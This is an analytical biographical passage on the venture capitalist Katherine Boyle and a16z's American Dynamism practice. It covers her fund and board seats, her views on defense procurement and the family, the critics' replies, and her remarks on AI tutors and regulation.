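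The second American Dynamism fund, at $1.176 billion, is nearly twice the size of the first. It was part of more than $15 billion that the firm announced in January 2026 (Horowitz, 2026, *Why Are We Here?*). American Dynamism's share of the total was about 8% both times, so the practice has grown along with the firm and remains a fairly small part of it. The firm's growth fund, which backs more mature companies, received $6.75 billion.

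In August 2026 the firm announced another $1.1 billion for its Machine Age Fund, which will invest in the hardware behind artificial intelligence, such as chips, data centers and robotics, according to Stanciuc's *a16z has raised $1.1bn to invest in the physical layer of AI* (2026). The fund is separate from American Dynamism, although robotics is close to what that practice already does. Ulevitch is one of the five people who signed the announcement and Boyle is not, according to the list of recent posts beside George and Raghuram's *Expanding the a16z Growth Fund and Platform* (2026).

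Accounts differ over who leads American Dynamism. Acquired introduced Boyle as its leader in 2022, while Semafor has called it Ulevitch's fund. The firm itself calls Boyle a "cofounder". The encyclopedia article *Andreessen Horowitz* names three general partners who manage the fund: Boyle, Ulevitch and Erin Price-Wright. Ulevitch announced Connor Love's hiring in July 2026.

### Boyle's company boards

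The firm's biography, in its November 2026 version, lists these positions:

| Company | Boyle's role | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Apex Space | Director | Builds satellites |
| Hadrian | Director | Makes precision parts |
| Northwood Space | Director | Builds ground stations for satellites |
| Saronic | Observer | Builds uncrewed boats |
| Castelion | Observer | Builds hypersonic missiles |
| FedEx | Director | Delivers packages and freight |

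FedEx is the exception, a large public company where Boyle's board seat does not come from a venture investment. She probably joined the board in late 2025 or 2026, because the speaker biography StepStone Group published in 2025 mentions neither FedEx nor Northwood. The other five companies all work in space, defense or manufacturing, which is further evidence of how far the practice has moved from the schools and housing of the launch essay.

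### The complaint about procurement

Seth Jones, a military strategy analyst, has observed that Boyle is concerned about the business climate and the way the government buys, and that she does not think the United States lacks advanced companies.

In the 2025 conversation with Horowitz, Andreessen and Ulevitch, she complained that the Pentagon decides which weapons to buy on five-year cycles, produces them on ten-year ones, and still depends on contractors that date from around the First World War. She called this a "Soviet style procurement system". If a start-up finishes a better drone one year after officials have settled their purchases for the next five, it may have to wait four years for a large order and pay its engineers with investors' money in the meantime. An old contractor can wait more easily because it has income from existing orders.

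The comparison exaggerates a real problem. Congress votes on military spending every year, and private companies compete for the contracts. When Andreessen asked whether the Pentagon really ran on five-year plans, Boyle replied that it depended on the program. Long commitments can also be useful. Hadrian's submarine plant in Alabama would be a reckless investment if the Navy could change its plans every year.

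### Militarism and safeguards

In 2025, William Hartung and Ben Freeman, researchers who argue for lower military spending, made the broadest criticism of the practice. They wrote that Boyle and Ulevitch present private companies as "central players in shaping the future of the planet" and promote a new kind of militarism without safeguards.

The first half of this is a fair reading of the launch essay, in which Boyle wrote that government could no longer meet its citizens' needs without the technology sector. The second half is also hard to dismiss, because she gave many reasons to build defense companies and proposed no limit on what they should build. A teaser on a16z's *American Dynamism* web page presents autonomous weapons as a choice between America building them first and letting Beijing set "the rules of war". It leaves out the possibility that governments agree on limits.

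In the firm's defense, elected governments, not start-ups, decide when to go to war, and they can write rules for the weapons they buy. Ulevitch relied on this argument when he defended Flock. It holds only if the rules are good and the companies do not weaken them.

At the Fortune conference in October 2024, Boyle defended her investments as a way to prevent a future war, or to keep it quick or precise. In that answer, she did not address who should approve a strike when software selects the target, what an investor should do if a customer uses a weapon unlawfully, or the possibility that a rival responds by building more weapons of its own.

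Her later remarks are hard to reconcile with the hope for a quick war. In the 2025 conversation she said that Silicon Valley had only recently begun to think about "wars of mass". Ukraine had shown that a thousand-dollar drone could destroy a system worth hundreds of millions, so the United States needed many machines cheap enough to lose. She worried that China could make them faster. A country that can replace its losses may well deter an attack, which supports the first part of her answer to Fortune. But an army needs that capacity because it expects a long war with heavy losses, and the war in Ukraine has been neither quick nor especially precise.

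Andreessen's appointment to a Pentagon advisory board in 2026 raised a more specific question about conflicts of interest, because he can now advise the military on technology while his firm owns parts of companies that sell to it. That January, Horowitz had written that America would probably lose its lead in technology if the firm failed to push national policy in the right direction. Andreessen knows the subject, having first pitched software to the Pentagon in 1994, and a seat on the board is not evidence that he has misused it. Disclosing his holdings and staying out of discussions about companies his firm has invested in would address the most direct conflict. These steps would do much less about general advice, since almost any recommendation to buy more from start-ups would benefit a firm that has just raised $1.176 billion to invest in them.

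## Her public voice and its critics, 2022 to 2026

Boyle both invests in American Dynamism and promotes it in public. Her X account, @KTmBoyle, had about 128,000 followers in June 2026. She also writes a Substack newsletter, The Rambler, publishes essays in magazines, and hosts or joins episodes of the firm's podcasts.

She uses X to lobby and to publish. In December 2021, during the Reagan National Defense Forum, an annual meeting of defense officials and contractors in California, she posted "Time is Running Out with Silicon Valley", meaning that start-ups would give up on the military unless the Pentagon learned to buy faster. In February 2025 she posted the text of a long speech on technology and the family. Gil Duran, a journalist who attacked the speech in The Nerd Reich's *Tech Elites vs. Government*, wrote that it seemed to have appeared nowhere else.

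She writes more about philosophy in her newsletter. In January 2022 she recommended five books for venture capitalists, and that year she called Peter Thiel's *Zero to One* "the canonical example of venture capital as philosophy." She told Politico in August 2023 that people could learn more about the future from Aristotle or Plato than from the greatest science fiction authors.

### How to Win the Fight for America

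Boyle's *How to Win the Fight for America* (2023) began as a speech to a defense investment conference in Washington on November 15, five weeks after Hamas attacked Israel. The Free Press published it a few days later. She opened by admitting that Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which came within months of her 2021 warning, was a stronger argument for defense technology than any she could make.

She then described how an enemy could defeat the United States without firing a shot. Americans would come to fear technology and distrust the people who build it. Old companies would grow too big to fail and crush the small ones. Fentanyl would keep killing 100,000 people a year, and TikTok would give China access to "the anxious minds of teenagers". Worst of all, people would stop believing in anything. She cited a Wall Street Journal poll in which, she said, fewer than 30% of people called patriotism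 important, down from 70% two decades earlier.

Her remedy is dynamism, which she defines as "growth, movement, momentum, and opportunity", and she sees missiles and drones as a means to it. She argued that if America lost this silent war, it would be because the people building the weapons doubted that their work was good, not because they lacked engineering skill. She said she asks aspiring founders about their beliefs rather than their revenue goals.

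Defense start-ups can plausibly help with part of her list, since they compete with the old contractors. It is much less clear how they would make people more religious or more attached to their neighbors. Boyle called technology "the escape hatch from a nihilistic world" without explaining how the escape would work. She also praised 25 years of technological growth in her launch essay, which is awkward for her because patriotism declined over largely the same period.

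She was more practical in an interview with Bari Weiss, the founder of The Free Press, in early 2024. In the edited version that The Free Press published, Boyle said a "talent crisis" was behind every other problem in defense. Paul Volcker, a former head of the Federal Reserve, had led a commission in the 1980s on the loss of able people from the civil service. Boyle thought the same loss had since spread to the large defense contractors, whose best engineers left for Silicon Valley. She wanted talented people to make careers in government. She also broadened the meaning of her slogan, saying that starting a family or a neighborhood business was in the spirit of American dynamism.

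### The Great Tech-Family Alliance

Boyle made the family her main subject a year later. On February 24, 2025, she gave the keynote at a conference that the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative research organization in Washington, held with The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society. AEI's *Dignity and Dynamism* (2025) advertised a discussion of whether new technologies were helping or harming the American family and what role the state should play. Tablet magazine published her speech in March. RealClearBooks' *The Great Tech-Family Alliance* (2025) reproduces the opening of the speech, in which she welcomes Donald Trump's praise of technology in his inaugural address after "years of denigration by Washington".

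Boyle's argument starts with the claim that "All of history is a war between the family and the state." She said a family's authority comes from lineage, not from any ruler, so authoritarian governments attack the family first. Her examples were the Soviet Union, which she said removed Christian imagery because the Holy Family is at the heart of the church, and China, which limited couples to one child. She added that the Christian story begins with a birth and that the Holy Family's line ends with a mother watching the state torture and murder her son.

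She described the 20th century in the same way, saying that factories and then companies drew mothers and fathers out of the home, and that two world wars strengthened governments while destroying millions of families. She said the family now seems to sit comfortably inside the state only because the state has been winning for decades.

Boyle brought technology into her argument with the saying that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. During the Cold War, business owners, religious conservatives and foreign policy hawks worked together against communism, and she thought a new authoritarianism called for a new coalition. She said technology companies could side with the state or with "decentralized authority". In her view, the largest companies sided with the state during the pandemic and became pawns of a "censorship apparatus". She considered the family the greatest decentralized authority,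 and said the early internet rested on the same philosophy because its builders wanted no central power to control it.

She proposed remote work as a way for parents to earn a living at home, and named the craft marketplace Etsy and the influencer economy as examples. She also proposed AI tutors to make a good education cheaper, and said online platforms could raise the status of family life: "Meme it and we will be it."

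The history is the weakest part of Boyle's argument. Duran pointed out that factory owners took parents out of the home in search of profit, and that democratic governments responded with child labor laws and social insurance. Even if the history were right, her conclusion would not follow, because a government and a technology company can both harm the same family. Duran, in turn, overstated Boyle's claim when he took her to be saying that all governments are always bad, since she named authoritarianism as the family's greatest enemy. He credited her with a rousing defense of remote work, and noted that its main opponents were businesses, including Elon Musk's.

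The speech is also hard to reconcile with her job. In 2023 she had proudly quoted Alexis de Tocqueville, the French observer of early America, who wrote that a few individuals will always lose in business "but the State is always a gainer". Fifteen months later, her speech portrayed the state as an enemy that war makes stronger. Boyle's companies sell weapons to that state. She could say that, like many American conservatives, she wants a government that is powerful abroad and modest at home, or repeat her answer to Fortune that better weapons prevent wars. But if states do grow at the family's expense when they fight, arming one well is a risk she needed to discuss.

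### The replies

After the speech, Ari Schulman, the editor of The New Atlantis, questioned her on stage. He said social conservatives had spent fifteen years treating technology as the villain, and asked whether she agreed with them and wanted to turn the industry around, or thought they had been mistaken. According to The New Atlantis' *A new alliance between tech and the family?*, Boyle replied that critics worried too much about digital innovation, and lately about AI in particular. She said they should worry much more about biological innovation, which she said came from the biotech industry and not from Silicon Valley. She shifted the blame to another industry and left open whether social media had harmed families, the main issue in Schulman's question.

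The journal then asked four writers to respond in its Summer 2025 issue: Christine Rosen, Patrick Deneen, Nadia Asparouhova and Leah Libresco Sargeant.

In *Look at what technologists do, not what they say*, published in The New Atlantis, Rosen, a senior fellow at AEI, examined Boyle's examples. She agreed that governments had overreached during the pandemic by closing schools and playgrounds. But she wrote that the average Etsy seller makes less than $3,000 a year and that only 26% of the shops could count as successful full-time businesses. Those figures show that Etsy rarely replaces a salary, but they weaken Boyle's argument less if a parent wants only some extra income, which may be all that many sellers expect.

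Rosen's next example, Roblox, is harder for Boyle to answer. Andreessen Horowitz invested $150 million in the online gaming platform in 2020, and almost half of its users were 13 or younger. Rosen argued that the platform keeps children indoors and teaches them to sell their labor for digital currency. The firm invested before Boyle joined, but Roblox is the kind of product social conservatives had in mind when they called technology the villain. Rosen also rejected the separation between Silicon Valley and biotech. She named Orchid Health, which sells genetic screening of embryos to prospective parents, as a Silicon Valley company.

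Deneen, a political theorist who had taught Boyle at Georgetown, agreed with her about authoritarian regimes but argued that various technologies had been "more effective in undermining and even displacing the family". He also thought her solutions depended on help from the same state she denounced. In the speech, for example, Boyle said that one-to-one teaching should be "the right of all children in America", and somebody would have to guarantee that right and pay for the teaching when families could not.

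Asparouhova, who writes about the culture of the technology industry, was friendlier. *Silicon Valley's Emerging Pro-Family Movement*, by jger15, reposts a passage, probably from her reply, that describes the speech as "a sign of a new song" in the tech world, and a hopeful one, though still as vague as the industry's first ventures into politics. TBPN Digest's *Silicon Valley's pro-family rhetoric clashes with the reality of tech's always-on culture* (2025) draws on her argument to explain what is missing. Technology companies pay enormous sums to people who give everything to their work, so a talented employee may reasonably fear that having children will cost them a career worth $100 million or more. The digest suggests that venture capitalists pay for childcare and that companies plan for parental leave from the start, steps that Boyle's industry could take without government action.

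Boyle continued to make the case in April 2025, when she discussed the speech on The Dynamist's *Tech and the Family* (2025), a podcast episode that presents empowering the family as the proper aim of innovation. She also gave an interview of almost three hours on the Shawn Ryan Show that year, and a16z's list of its topics placed the birth rate and family structure well before Anduril.

By the summer of 2026, The New Atlantis had published *The Tech–Trad Alliance*, which treated Boyle's speech as the best statement of the partnership between technologists and traditionalists and declared that partnership dead within a year. The administration was promoting AI and repeatedly trying to stop states from restricting it, while online gambling spread and access to abortion pills expanded. The essay traces the failure to a disagreement about human nature. Conservatives think people have fixed limits,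 such as a body, a family and a home, that technology should respect, while AI enthusiasts tend to see limits as problems to solve.

The essay describes a prominent but unnamed Silicon Valley investor who promised that AI would create a flood of small businesses. When pressed for an example, the investor mentioned AI replacements for call centers. The writer objected that a single mother who loses her call-center job to such a business needs work immediately. This is a serious problem for Boyle, because she wanted technology to give parents more jobs they could do from home, and call-center work is among the easier jobs to do that way. The rest of the essay's verdict concerns federal policy, which she does not control. Remote work and AI tutors might still help families even if the political coalition has failed.

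### Politics and institutions

Boyle met JD Vance, the future vice president, while she was at General Catalyst and he was working for Mithril Capital, one of Thiel's firms. She hosted a party for the release of his 2016 memoir, *Hillbilly Elegy*. In a 2025 interview she recalled him as one of "only a handful of people saying these things in 2016 or 2017", referring to views on technology close to her own.

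In March 2025 Vance spoke at the American Dynamism Summit, which Andreessen Horowitz holds every year in Washington. Emma Green of The New Yorker saw members of Congress, founders, investors and Defense Department officials give him a standing ovation while a country song about a forty-hour week played. Vance told them that innovation "cannot be a race to the bottom". The summit is commercial as well as political, since founders who want to sell to the Pentagon can meet people who work there.

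Boyle also joined the board of the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University that favors free markets, in January 2023. She was on the board of The Free Press until Paramount Skydance bought it in 2025, according to a16z, which presents both positions as part of her support for free speech and open inquiry. The Free Press also published her essays, and its founder interviewed her. Those pieces are a good guide to her views, though they are a poor source of hard questions given her ties to the publication.

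### Two profiles

The New Yorker and The New York Times both profiled her in 2025. Green's May article, "Building Drones—for the Children?", discussed the connection Boyle draws between weapons and families. Green described American Dynamism as both a set of investments and a moral claim that America is good and that making it stronger is good too. She explained that the practice would invest in SpaceX, which has large government contracts, but not in Tesla, which mainly sells cars to consumers. Boyle's own test is looser, since it also includes companies that the government only regulates, as it does carmakers.

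Julia Black's profile in the Times, published in October, focused more on Boyle's influence. According to AlterNet's *Right-wing techqueen launches 'moral crusade' to connect with 'MAGA land'*, Black wrote that Boyle's thesis had produced a language of "patriotic investing", copycat funds and a rising class of conservative founders. Black also reported that Boyle sees the country's crisis as "spiritual", with low birth rates as one symptom. The article included Boyle's just war memo and Duran's judgment, which he repeated in *Andreessen VC Pushes 'American Dynamism' Agenda*, that the movement was "an idolatry of wealth, nationalism and weaponry".

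The Times headline called Boyle the tech right's "own Phyllis Schlafly", after the activist who led the campaign against the Equal Rights Amendment in the 1970s. Both women made the family central to a conservative movement. But the comparison is misleading about work, because Schlafly defended the full-time homemaker, while Boyle asks employers and technology companies to make it easier for mothers to earn money.

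### What she has said about AI

Boyle's clearest statement about AI concerns schools. In the 2025 speech, she said AI was about to transform how children learn, and that people should use it to build "infinitely patient and extremely knowledgeable tutors for every child in this country". She based this on a 1984 finding by the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom. The average student with a personal tutor scored about two standard deviations higher than the average student in an ordinary class, which would put the tutored student ahead of roughly 98% of students in ordinary classes.

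Rosen objected that Bloom's tutors were people, and that a child's relationship with a teacher is part of why tutoring works. Later research on human tutoring has also generally found much smaller gains than Bloom did. AI tutors would be cheaper and may still prove very good, but Bloom's result cannot show how good they are. Trials that compare children who use AI tutors with similar children who don't would be much better evidence.

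She has been less specific about regulation. She told Weiss that it was dangerous to convince regulators that building things is bad, and in her answer to Schulman she treated worry about AI as a distraction from biotech. *The Right to Bear Technology* (Boyle, 2025), an essay for The Free Press, borrowed the language of the Second Amendment, which suggests that she regards access to technology as a freedom the government should protect. These remarks don't show which rules for AI, if any, she would accept.

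The firm's podcasts add less than their titles suggest. She has recorded episodes with Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, on what the title calls the "Zero-Sum AI Race", and on parenting and work under the title "Building Agents at Home". *Sarah Rogers* (Rogers and Boyle, 2026) is a conversation about AI, free speech and diplomacy, recorded at that year's summit with Rogers, the under secretary of state for public diplomacy. The firm's summary mentions the risks of censorship and overregulation but does not attribute those concerns to Boyle.

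Boyle has said even less publicly about AI in weapons, although many of her companies make weapons. In the Weiss interview, Anduril founder Palmer Luckey argued forcefully for autonomous weapons and claimed that countries seeking to ban them want to cripple the United States. Boyle's comments in the published excerpt were about talent, risk and the value of building things.
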